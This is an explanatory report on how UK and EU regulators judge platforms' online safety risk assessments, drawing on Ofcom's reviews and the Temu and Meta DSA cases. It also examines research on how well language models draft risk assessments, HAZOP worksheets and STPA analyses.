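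The list of examples also includes a change in staff numbers that may affect the resources available to assess and reduce risk. This supports the argument, made in the June 2025 letter about Meta, that automating risk review may require a risk assessment. A platform could reply that the duty covers only changes likely to have a significant effect on users' risk, and that its software reviews products just as well as its former staff did. But to support the second claim, someone would have to compare the software's reviews with those of experts.

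### What the record has to contain

Section 23 requires the provider to keep an easily understood written record of "all aspects" of every assessment, including how the provider carried it out and the findings. In its *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026), Ofcom asks for the evidence, a summary of the reasoning behind each rating, and an account of how any existing controls affected that rating. Providers should also keep earlier versions, normally for at least three years.

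The record should state who completed the assessment, who is responsible for it and who approved it. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties record keeping template* has a box for each. The record should also give the date of any review, but Ofcom does not ask for the reviewer's name in its guidance. Ofcom's public statement of June 2025 was slightly broader, because it referred to the staff who reviewed an assessment as well as those who completed and approved it.

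When a model wrote the text, it isn't clear whether the "completed by" box should name the employee who typed the prompt, the specialist who checked the ratings or the manager who submitted the file. Ofcom revised its record-keeping guidance in June 2026, a year after the letter, and did not mention AI drafting. But the Act may already require some disclosure. If a model proposed the ratings, that seems to be part of how the assessment "was carried out", so a record that left it out would arguably be incomplete. No court or regulator appears to have decided the point.

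Ofcom also expects providers to write the record "contemporaneously" (while they do the assessment). This matters more when a language model writes the record, because it can give convincing reasons for a decision that somebody made months earlier on other grounds. A reader could not tell from the text alone that the reasons were written after the decision.

### What Ofcom found in the first year

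Providers had to complete their illegal content assessments by 16 March 2025 and their first children's assessments by 24 July. According to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK’s Online Safety Act*, Ofcom then collected 72 illegal content assessments and 32 children's assessments. The 104 records totalled over 10,000 pages, an average of nearly 100 each. Linklaters reports that Ofcom found many of them comprehensive and well written.

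Ofcom still found "notable issues", and its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) listed five areas for improvement. According to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), Ofcom told 11 providers that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or further information. It also asked five providers to reconsider their ratings.

Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* notes that 69 of the 104 records failed to name a responsible person. Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* gives a breakdown from Nicole Nolan of Ofcom's governance and risk management team. Only 29% of the illegal content records and 44% of the children's records named someone, and 56% of the illegal content records showed that the provider had reported the findings through appropriate governance channels.

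The table lists the five areas and how having a model write the draft would probably affect each one. The last column is a judgement about how models tend to write, because Ofcom did not report how providers drafted their records.

| Area for improvement | What went wrong | What a model's draft would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering every kind of content | Many providers did not assess each kind separately | Repair it, because a complete set of headings is easy to generate |
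| Analysing features | Many did not identify the risks of particular functions, such as encrypted messaging | Repair much of it, if the model has an accurate list of the functions |
| Confidence in controls | Providers described safety measures without showing that they worked | Hide it behind a fuller description of each measure |
| Relevant evidence | Providers gave little support for their ratings, especially the low ones | Hide it behind plausible reasons |
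| Risk governance | Most records named no responsible person | Fill the box, whether or not that person knows what is in the assessment |

### The faults that good writing hides

Nolan said that when providers grouped similar harms together, Ofcom could not tell whether they had assessed each one separately, or some of them at all. A language model would separate the entries, but it might write nearly the same paragraph under each. Ofcom would then lose a useful warning sign without gaining an assessment. A model could also work from an out-of-date template. Ofcom's guidance listed 17 kinds of priority illegal content in the first year, so a model working from last year's record could produce a tidy document that omits cyberflashing, which was not among them.

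Unsupported low ratings are more serious because they can determine which safety measures a service adopts. A model might write, "Given robust moderation, proactive detection and clear community guidelines, the residual risk of grooming is assessed as low." This sounds like a conclusion but contains no evidence. To support it, the provider would need to know how much grooming its detection tools miss, how quickly moderators act on reports and whether offenders can open new accounts. A bare "low" in a spreadsheet would be equally unsupported, but a reader would be more likely to question it.

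Wiggin's *What can we learn* explains Ofcom's view that a lack of evidence of harm does not show a lack of harm, and that a provider should use the "negligible" rating only where the evidence shows the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely. Similarly, Nolan said Ofcom would expect encrypted and file-sharing services to choose a higher rating because they cannot see much of what their users do.

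A polished draft can mislead when it relies on poor data, such as children's stated ages. Many providers relied on the ages that users gave when they signed up, although children often lie about their age to get an account. A model with access to that data could calculate the share of users under 13 to one decimal place and build a careful argument on it, but the figure could be badly wrong even though the arithmetic was right. Ofcom expects a provider to take a conservative view of how many children use its service and how young they are, unless it checks ages with a highly effective method.

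Nolan said that providers also described their moderation measures and policies without explaining how effective these were or how they reduced particular harms. A model can use the company's policy documents to describe how a moderation system is supposed to work, but judging whether it does work requires test results. If nobody has run the tests, the honest entry is that the provider doesn't know whether the system works.

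Wiggin describes a record that Ofcom praised. A video games company had user controls and moderation but still rated its remaining risk of illegal hate speech as high, because of the size of the service and the significance of reports about voice chat. A model could have written that entry if it had the reports. A provider could also ask a model to list every low rating that has no data behind it, though a team that wants a low rating is unlikely to do so. Whether a model hides these faults or exposes them therefore depends largely on what the provider asks it to do.

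### Snapchat's revisions

Ofcom raised concerns about Snap's illegal content risk assessment for Snapchat, and Snap sent a revised version. Ofcom decided that the changes had not dealt with its concerns. According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026), Snap did not appear to have addressed every kind of priority illegal content or given each kind an overall risk level. Where Snap had given a level, it may not have reflected how likely the content was to occur on Snapchat, or how likely people were to use the service to commit an offence.

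Ofcom then told Snap that it was considering enforcement action. Snap's senior management and others assured Ofcom that the company would carry out a full review. Ofcom offered Snap "compliance remediation", a short last chance for a provider to fix a problem before Ofcom opens a formal investigation. Snap reassessed its ratings for all the harms it had identified and submitted a new record on 1 December 2025. Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" in the new record and closed the process on 15 January 2026.

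Ofcom did not publish the ratings or say which kinds of content had been missing. But it said in April that the improved assessment would mean Snapchat had to put a broad range of safety measures in place, which suggests that at least some ratings went up.

Ofcom said explicitly that closing the process did not mean it had found Snap's new assessment compliant. Remediation replaced an investigation, so Ofcom never formally decided whether Snap had broken the law, either with the earlier versions or with the last one. It decided only to take no further action "at this time". Other platforms therefore can't treat Snap's final record as an approved model, even if they manage to see it.

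Nothing in Ofcom's account suggests that a language model wrote any of Snap's versions. A model could have addressed the first of Ofcom's two concerns in a few minutes by adding the missing kinds of content. But if someone had then asked it to strengthen the explanations, it could have produced a longer defence of the same doubtful ratings. Snap had to reconsider the ratings themselves, and a platform that uses a model to answer Ofcom's comments could easily improve the rest of its assessment without doing so.

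### The second round

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent legally binding notices to 30 providers, covering 43 services and more than 70 assessments. The providers had until 31 July to submit their updated records, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment*. Ofcom (2025) had warned providers that they would have to name the person responsible, and that it would take enforcement action where they had not made necessary improvements. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

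Ofcom added cyberflashing to its guidance as the eighteenth kind of illegal content on 25 June, about five weeks before the deadline. Its April announcement gave no date for publishing the round's results. Ofcom said it would use the responses to identify gaps and drive improvements, much as it had in the first year.

According to the December 2025 bulletin, Ofcom also planned to check whether providers assess risks before introducing new AI features. This concerns AI in the product, such as a chatbot inside a messaging app, so it leaves open whether a provider may use AI to write the chatbot's risk assessment.

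### Whether Ofcom has been too lenient

The Molly Rose Foundation, which coordinated the 2025 letter about Meta, thinks Ofcom has let platforms play down their risks. In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), the foundation pointed out that no platform had rated itself high-risk for showing children content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. Only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high rating for suicide offences. (These are not the 69 records that named nobody.) One major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

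The charity compared these ratings with research on what teenagers see. In one of its own studies, over 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful suicide, self-harm or intense depression content. This shows what a recommender can do to one account, but not how often it happens. A separate study, which is better evidence of frequency, found that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

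Ofcom's own guidance gives the charity some support. Ofcom says that when a harm is severe, even a small number of instances means the service is not low-risk. Encouraging someone to kill themselves is among the most severe online harms. Some of the 69 services may have had good evidence that it was very unlikely on their sites, and others may have chosen "medium", but it is hard to believe that only one warranted a high rating.

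Ofcom's "outstanding concerns" about several providers were reasons to investigate, and it had not made formal findings, so the Molly Rose Foundation goes too far when it treats these concerns as proof of clear-cut breaches. Legally, Ofcom did not endorse most of the ratings by asking only five platforms to reconsider theirs, although the charity argued that it had done so tacitly. Closing the Snapchat process likewise did not approve Snap's assessment. In practice, though, a platform that hears nothing further can keep its low rating and the shorter list of safety measures that comes with it.

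Ofcom argues that its approach gets results faster. All 11 providers with serious problems changed their assessments or supplied more information, and Snapchat did so without a formal investigation, which could have taken far longer. Private feedback also suits a first year, when many providers had never done this kind of assessment. But other platforms learn much less from it than they would from a published decision explaining why a particular rating was wrong.

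The charity also complained that Ofcom was, in the charity's word, "relaxed" about Meta using generative AI to produce its risk assessments, as long as they were suitable and sufficient. That position fits Ofcom's guidance, which is about the content of an assessment and the people accountable for it. It also matches the reasoning in the workplace cases, where the courts examined what an assessment had missed. But Ofcom mostly judges an assessment by reading the record. In the first year, it could use missing sections and ratings without explanations to decide where to look, and machine drafting will remove many of those signs.

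There is little sign yet that the assessments have made children safer. In November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, said that a recent Ofcom report on children's exposure to harmful content showed no significant change nine months after the children's safety duties came into force (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Those nine months ended before the second-round deadline, so the finding reflects the first year's assessments and the measures that followed from them.

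## What the EU Digital Services Act requires of an assessment

Ofcom closed the Snapchat process without deciding whether Snap's assessment was adequate, but the European Commission has ruled on an assessment's adequacy under the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. One of Temu's faults was relying on general information about online shopping. A language model also tends to produce general information when it is given few details about the company.

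### Which companies must assess which risks

The duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the Commission and national regulators. A person can count as an active recipient by viewing a page, without having an account or buying anything. Temu had about 93.7 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures*. The Commission designated it as a very large platform in May 2024, and its first assessment was due in late September.

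These companies must assess their "systemic risks", which Article 34 groups into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes the sale of dangerous or counterfeit products
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to children, and to people's physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence

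The DSA's risk categories are much broader than the 18 kinds of illegal content in Ofcom's guidance, and it has no equivalent of Ofcom's four-level rating. A marketplace that sells phone chargers has to consider risks to elections as well as the risk of fires, although it can presumably cover elections briefly because the assessment must be proportionate to the risks.

### Diligent and specific

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a provider to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks. "Diligently" describes how the company carries out the assessment, whereas the British phrase "suitable and sufficient" describes the assessment itself. On a literal reading, a company that files a model's output unread is in breach even if the output is right. The Temu case doesn't test that reading, because the Commission inferred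 a lack of diligence from flaws in the assessment.

The DSA's text also requires an assessment to be "specific to their services" and lists factors that a provider must consider. In UK workplace law, the courts had to work out a similar requirement, that an assessment should fit the work as people actually do it. The table applies each DSA factor to phone chargers, with illustrative examples that do not come from official guidance.

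| Factor in Article 34 | A question for a marketplace that sells phone chargers |
| --- | --- |
| Recommender and other algorithmic systems | Does a cheap, popular charger keep its prominence after buyers report that it overheats? |
| Content moderation | How many unsafe chargers do the checks miss, and how soon does a removed listing reappear? |
| Terms and conditions, and their enforcement | Does a seller who breaks the safety rules lose the account or only the listing? |
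| Advertising systems | Can a seller pay to promote a charger that nobody has checked? |
| Data practices | Does the platform use purchase histories to show the cheapest electronics to the people most likely to buy them? |

A provider must also analyse how people could manipulate the service, for example with fake accounts, and how quickly illegal content could spread. It must account for regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment based only on English-language complaints would miss much of what happens in Poland or Portugal.

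The articles contain little about evidence. There is more in the recitals, which explain the articles and guide their interpretation. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, they advise providers to use the best available information and scientific insights and to test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks. To judge severity, a provider could consider how many people a harm might affect and whether it is reversible.

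Providers must assess their risks at least once a year and before they launch any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The DSA does not define "critical impact", though it sounds like a higher threshold than the "significant change" that triggers a new assessment in the UK. A company that uses a model to write assessments quickly has less excuse for deciding that a new feature falls below the threshold.

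### Mitigation and the management body

Article 35 requires the provider to act on its findings. The provider's measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to the specific risks it has identified. They can include changing a recommender system, improving moderation or verifying users' ages, and the provider must consider their effect on fundamental rights. A vague assessment makes it hard to tailor measures to risks. For example, a marketplace that has written only that "some sellers may offer unsafe products" has not identified which sellers or products its measures should target.

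Article 41 requires each provider to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational work. The compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies and properly reports all its systemic risks. The management body, usually the board of directors, must approve and review the company's strategies for managing these risks at least once a year. It must give risk management enough time and take an active part in decisions about it.

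The organisations that wrote to Ofcom about Meta in June 2025 objected that risk assessment would pass to product teams and engineers. Under the DSA, a product team could still answer a questionnaire that a model turns into a draft, but the independent compliance officers would remain responsible for what the draft left out. Article 41 requires directors to understand the risks well enough to make decisions about them, though not to write the assessment or approve every line. That understanding is difficult to gain if they have read only a model's summary of a model-written draft.

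### What the official guidance leaves open

Companies have little official guidance on how good an assessment has to be. The Commission can issue guidelines under Article 35, but these cover measures for reducing particular risks, such as its 2024 guidelines on elections. The Board must also publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to mitigate them. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes the first report as a 48-page document based on data from the platforms. Scott (2025) writes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that officials had spent a year going through the platforms' assessments and audits.

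A critique of that first report, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), argues that the report mostly compiles what others had written and so does not deliver the risk-based approach the DSA calls for. If that is right, the Board's report is a poor guide to what makes an assessment adequate. It could also mislead a company that uses a model to draft its assessment. Because the report surveys risks across all large platforms, it is an obvious source to give the model, but the resulting draft would cover the official concerns without containing anything specific to the company's service.

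The DSA does not specify how much evidence is enough, how to rate a risk or what distinguishes a diligent assessment from a careless one. It does not mention machine drafting either, and the Commission does not appear to have published guidance on it. Some people want clearer benchmarks, but DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* reports a discussion in which many participants preferred to keep the idea of systemic risk broad, because a narrow definition adopted too early could limit what the law achieves. Machine drafting strengthens both positions, because benchmarks would give regulators something firmer to check than the quality of the prose, but a model could easily write to a published benchmark.

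### The three faults in Temu's assessment

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Temu on 31 October 2024, about a month after the first assessment fell due. It announced its preliminary view on 28 July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025) and fined Temu ten months later. The full decision does not appear to be public. The main official account is the Commission's press release *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), which describes three faults but does not give Temu's own risk ratings.

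Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about the e-commerce sector instead of specific evidence about its own service. The Commission counts public reports and product tests as specific evidence, so the requirement covers more than internal data. An assessment could meet part of the requirement by using what consumer groups and safety authorities have already found on the platform.

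Temu had also seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal products. To check this, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products as ordinary customers would. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from EU customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

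These results do not show what share of all products on Temu is illegal. The testers chose particular types of product, customs officers may well concentrate on suspicious parcels, and the Commission's announcement does not include the percentages. But the test results were consistent with the official data, and both concerned common products that can injure people. Temu could have run similar tests by buying products and sending them to a laboratory. The Commission's reasoning therefore resembles that of the Court of Appeal in *Allison*, which judged an employer by what a proper investigation would have shown.

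The third fault was that Temu had not properly assessed how the design of its service, namely its recommender systems and its programmes for promoting products through affiliated influencers, could spread illegal products further. A recommender that promotes products that sell well could show an unsafe charger to more people because it is cheap and popular. Influencers in an affiliate programme earn commission on the sales they generate, so they have a reason to promote the same charger to followers who were not looking for one.

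Article 34's list of factors does not include influencer programmes, but the list is not exhaustive, and a provider must assess any systemic risk that stems from the design, functioning or use of its service. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, quotes Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University as saying that the Commission had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor of this kind. AliExpress, a competitor of Temu, made binding commitments in June 2025 that covered its own affiliate programme, and it avoided a fine. A model that works through the five listed factors could easily omit influencers unless someone told it how Temu finds its customers.

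In *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin draws the general lesson that assessments must be evidence-based, specific to the platform and robust enough to address how its design may contribute to consumer harm. That seems a fair reading, although without the full decision nobody outside the case can say how much evidence would have satisfied the Commission.

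### Temu's objections and its action plan

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. In a statement that Jahangir quotes, a spokesperson said the decision concerned the company's first DSA assessment, from 2024, and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". Temu also said it had engaged constructively with the Commission and had since strengthened its risk assessment, governance and user protection.

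The argument that this was a first attempt gives some reason for a smaller fine. Temu had only about four months between designation and its deadline, and Ofcom responded to weak first-year assessments mostly with private feedback. But the argument is a poor defence to the breach itself, because the DSA has no trial year. Temu's account of the decision is also incomplete. The three published faults do relate to the 2024 assessment, but the Commission also considered an interim report from 2025, when Temu already knew it was under investigation. Jahangir reports that in February 2025 the consumer organisation BEUC published its own tests of toys from Temu. The worst result was 240 times the legal limit for phthalates, a group of chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

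The decision required Temu to submit an action plan by 28 August 2026, and the Commission accepted the plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes its five measures. Temu will:

- carry out a risk analysis tailored to its own platform
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk
- assess the limits of its content moderation
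- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal products
- examine how people manipulate the service, including sellers who use its features to promote illegal listings

According to this account, the plan does not mention influencers by name, although Goanta had hoped it would address affiliate programmes directly. The plan also has no reported rule about who or what should write the next assessment.

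Temu must now produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that Temu has four months to produce it, while EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that the four months are for carrying out the whole plan. Either way, acceptance of the plan does not mean that Temu has carried it out.

On 17 November 2026, the Commission also took the preliminary view that Temu's product checks and sanctions were ineffective and its moderation weak (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). This separate case concerns Temu's safeguards under Article 35, and the Commission has not reached a final decision. The two cases show that a platform can pay a large fine for a poor assessment before anyone has decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

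### The preliminary findings against Meta

On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had breached the DSA over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the Board. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the risk of scam advertisements was. In particular, it did not look closely enough at tactics scammers used repeatedly. In one such tactic, an advertisement uses AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate a public figure and suggest that this person has profited from an investment. Users who click on it typically reach a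 fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

If the findings stand, they will make the specificity requirement more demanding than the Temu decision alone suggests. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, so the Commission's complaint is about the depth of the analysis. Naming a category of harm, such as "fraudulent advertising", gives a company little idea of what to change. Describing how scammers open fake accounts in bulk, whose faces they use and where their links lead would point to particular measures, such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks, both of which the Commission proposes.

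The Commission also said that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta appeared not to have learned from experience. A model asked to update last year's assessment could easily make this problem worse by refreshing the dates and wording so that the old analysis looks new. Nothing in the Commission's announcement suggests that this happened at Meta. Some of the four assessments must predate the automation plan that NPR reported in May 2025, and Meta said at the time that products in the EU would keep a separate review process.

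### A model that knows only the sector

There appears to be no public report that a language model wrote Temu's assessment, and consultants and compliance departments have long been able to write generic documents without one. The case is relevant to machine drafting because of the kind of fault the Commission punished.

Suppose a compliance officer asks a model for a DSA risk assessment of Temu and gives it only the company's name. The model can draw on years of public writing about counterfeit goods, dangerous electronics and unreliable sellers. It doesn't have figures for how many chargers Temu removed last month, or failed to remove, unless the company has published them. It might write, "Third-party sellers may offer products that do not comply with EU safety requirements, particularly in categories such as electronics and toys." The sentence is true and names the kinds of product that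 the Commission had tested. But it is equally true of AliExpress and Shein, and it doesn't indicate how often a Temu customer would come across such a product.

This suggests checking a paragraph by replacing the company's name with a competitor's. If the paragraph is still true, it probably contains no evidence about the service. The check catches Temu's first fault fairly well but not the second, because a paragraph can pass by giving a false figure that is specific to Temu.

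A model that can search the web would do better, since it could find consumer groups' tests and regulators' warnings, which the Commission counts as specific evidence. It could also find other companies' assessments. Nineteen platforms and search engines published theirs in late 2024, and Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls this an important step towards transparency. But companies may remove confidential information before publication, so the public versions can lack some of the internal evidence that made the originals specific. A language model that imitates them will reproduce the structure and tone of an assessment more readily than its evidence.

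### A model connected to the platform's data

Meta or Temu could reasonably reply that nobody would use a model in this way. A large platform would connect it to internal records, and the result might be more specific than anything a human team could write. A marketplace of Temu's size receives complaints in all the EU's official languages, and a model can read them all, along with the refund requests, the moderators' decisions and the notices from safety authorities. It could detect, for example, that complaints about overheating chargers doubled in Slovakia in March, and trace most of them to four sellers. A human team would probably read only a sample, mostly in the languages its members speak.

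A model working as an agent could also help with the third fault. It could take the listings that moderators later removed as illegal, count how often the recommender had shown each one, and compare those counts with what a different ranking rule would have produced. It could do a similar count for influencers' sales links. Few companies could justify leaving this analysis out of an assessment once it took so little work, and the Commission could reasonably expect more from a platform that has these tools.

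Internal data still has gaps, which matter most when exposure is underestimated. A parent cannot see phthalates in a toy, so they won't complain about them. A badly insulated charger may work for months without giving its buyer a reason to complain. Ofcom's warning against treating a lack of complaints as a sign of low risk applies here too, however many complaints a model can read. The Commission had to buy the goods and have them tested to get the missing evidence. A model could suggest which products to buy, but the company would still have to pay for the tests and accept the results.

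The "reliable metrics" in Temu's action plan can also be hard to interpret. If removals of illegal listings rise by 40% in six months, moderation may have improved, or sellers may be listing more illegal products. A model can calculate the increase and describe both explanations, but it cannot determine which is correct from the removal records alone. Someone would need to draw a random sample of listings at the start and end of the period and have the products checked.

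Article 34 requires companies to assess new features before launch, when there is no usage data. A model drafting the assessment would have to rely on small trials, records from similar features and general knowledge, so the less a company tests, the more general the draft will be.

The recitals recommend gathering some evidence that is not in any database, through surveys, focus groups and round tables, and by involving, where appropriate, people whom the service may harm. A model can summarise what parents said about unsafe toys, but it can also generate a plausible discussion among parents who do not exist. A platform that used the invented discussion to test its assumptions would be testing them against the model's assumptions, and its own may have come from the model in the first place.

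## What language models find, miss and invent when they draft

Drafting a risk assessment involves finding the hazards, rating them, choosing controls and citing evidence. Language models do some of these tasks much better than others. A model can learn a great deal about the usual hazards of a trench or a lorry from published safety advice, but that advice doesn't include how often people get hurt at a particular depot.

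Several research teams have compared models' drafts with experts' work, many of them using models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Current models would probably make fewer reasoning errors, but a better model can't correct errors caused by missing facts about the site unless someone supplies those facts, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions.

### A university experiment set in a school

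In *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), Cambridge University's Department of Chemical Engineering and Biotechnology describes a risk assessment that its communications team asked ChatGPT to write for a simple hypothetical experiment with hydrochloric acid. ChatGPT set the experiment in a "School Science Laboratory" and advised following school or local guidelines to dispose of the acid. The department's own work involves pathogens, high-powered lasers and superconducting magnets.

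The team gave ChatGPT only a one-line request, so it had to guess where the experiment would take place. A school was a reasonable guess, because most people who handle hydrochloric acid in a simple experiment are probably pupils. A human consultant would have asked which laboratory it was, but ChatGPT produced a finished document. Anyone at Cambridge would notice this error. If ChatGPT had guessed a university laboratory, the draft would have looked right but would still have been based on no information about the room, its ventilation or the people working there.

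The department's safety manager, Jessica Fitzgibbon, said of AI that "it's not specific and a risk assessment has to be". That criticism is fair when the prompt contains no details. Her argument that AI cannot assess research nobody has done before is less convincing, because new experiments mostly combine known substances and equipment, which a researcher can describe to the model.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* reports a larger test of laboratory safety, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. It concludes that the models were still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

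### Working from a company's documents

Models do much better when they can read the employer's files. Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health*, compared the Deep Research tool of Perplexity, an AI search company, with an occupational physician who had more than 20 years' experience. Both assessed a multinational's Italian site, where about 200 people design, build and maintain electrical networks. Their lists of risks for eight job roles agreed by 93% on average, from 86% for warehouse workers to 100% for administrative staff and line supervisors. The tool also agreed with the physician on whether each of 134 workers was fit for the job, including the 38 cases in which the physician imposed limits or closer medical follow-up.

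The tool also produced a competent critique of the company's existing risk assessment, consistent with the physician's own analysis. The critique identified three problems: nobody had measured noise or vibration, the document did not record any consultation with workers, and the company often relied on protective equipment where measures such as ventilation would protect everyone.

These results are impressive, but the task was easier than it sounds because the existing assessment already listed the main hazards of each job. The tool probably had to organise hazards that somebody else had found. Vella et al. studied one company, and their benchmark was the judgement of one physician, who discussed the cases with two colleagues.

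In all seven disagreements about job risks, the physician listed a risk that the tool had left out. Five concerned the climate people work in, for roles such as electrician and construction worker. The other two concerned the danger to third parties from operating vehicles. The physician's work included inspecting the construction sites, while the tool had only documents. People don't always write down the weather, perhaps because it is obvious to anyone on site.

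### Worksheets that look right

Chemical plants use a more formal method called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. If the combination is "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could cause it, perhaps a failed pump or a closed valve. It then works out the consequences, such as an overheating reactor, and checks whether the existing safeguards are enough. The team records its answers in a worksheet that can run to dozens of pages.

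In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report that a multi-step language model workflow produced about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They present the output as a first draft for experts to review. Few companies publish their HAZOP studies, so Liang and Sin relied on experts' opinions and comparisons between workflows rather than validating the rows against industrial data.

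In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini) the same plant diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four had F1 scores above 86%. F1 combines how much of a model's output matches the expert's worksheet with how much of that worksheet the output covers. Llama, the cheapest model, cost about one US cent per worksheet.

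Lee and colleagues found that only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most, about 34 per worksheet, but even at 37%, only about 13 of those would have been valid.

A worksheet can score well on similarity and badly on validity because HAZOP entries use a small, repetitive vocabulary. The rows "valve fails closed, pressure rises upstream" and "valve fails open, pressure rises upstream" differ by one word, but in a simple pipe only the first makes sense. An engineer would have to trace the pipe to see the error. Some of the invalid scenarios may have come from misreading the diagram, and newer models can probably read diagrams better. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to judge a draft by how closely it resembles a good one.

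### Hazards that arise in combination

HAZOP examines one deviation at a time, so it can miss accidents in which several small things go wrong together or nothing breaks. In Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. In a car, for example, both the driver and the emergency braking software control the brakes. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short, and then looks for events that could make the action go wrong in that way. STPA can find a danger even when every component works as designed, as when a recommender promotes an unsafe phone charger because it sells well.

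This kind of checklist suits a language model, which doesn't tire of repetition. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that models were effective at working through it systematically, but this was the researchers' impression from a worked example, not a scored comparison with experts. In an early experiment, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to emergency braking and electricity demand management. They thought ChatGPT might be inadequate on its own but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration with people. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, still found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced alone, though ChatGPT's were generally better.

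Models have done worse when they had to notice that separate facts are dangerous together. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios built from sensor readings. When one reading exceeded its safety limit, the models were right at least 97.5% of the time. When several readings were high but each was below its limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. That result depends partly on Iqbal's judgement of which combinations deserved a warning, since two solvent vapours can add to each other's effects but a warm room and a noisy fan mostly don't.

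*LM-DSB* (2026) describes a clearer miss, by a system in which several AI agents write daily safety bulletins for building sites. In one test, workers were digging a trench in cold weather and using diesel heating. Diesel heaters can give off carbon monoxide, which can build up in a confined space and kill people. The system had documents about each factor but did not connect them. Its designers had deliberately used a small model, with about 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might well have made the connection.

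A reviewer who ticked off the headings would find nothing missing from a bulletin that covers the trench, the cold and the heater separately. To see the danger, the reviewer has to imagine a person in the trench with the heater running.

### Guessing the numbers

Many assessments turn each hazard into a number. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), manufacturers list the ways a product could fail and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. A failure with a severity of 8, a likelihood of 2 and a detection score of 5 gets 80. If the likelihood should have been 6, the number is 240, and the failure may move from near the bottom of the list to near the top.

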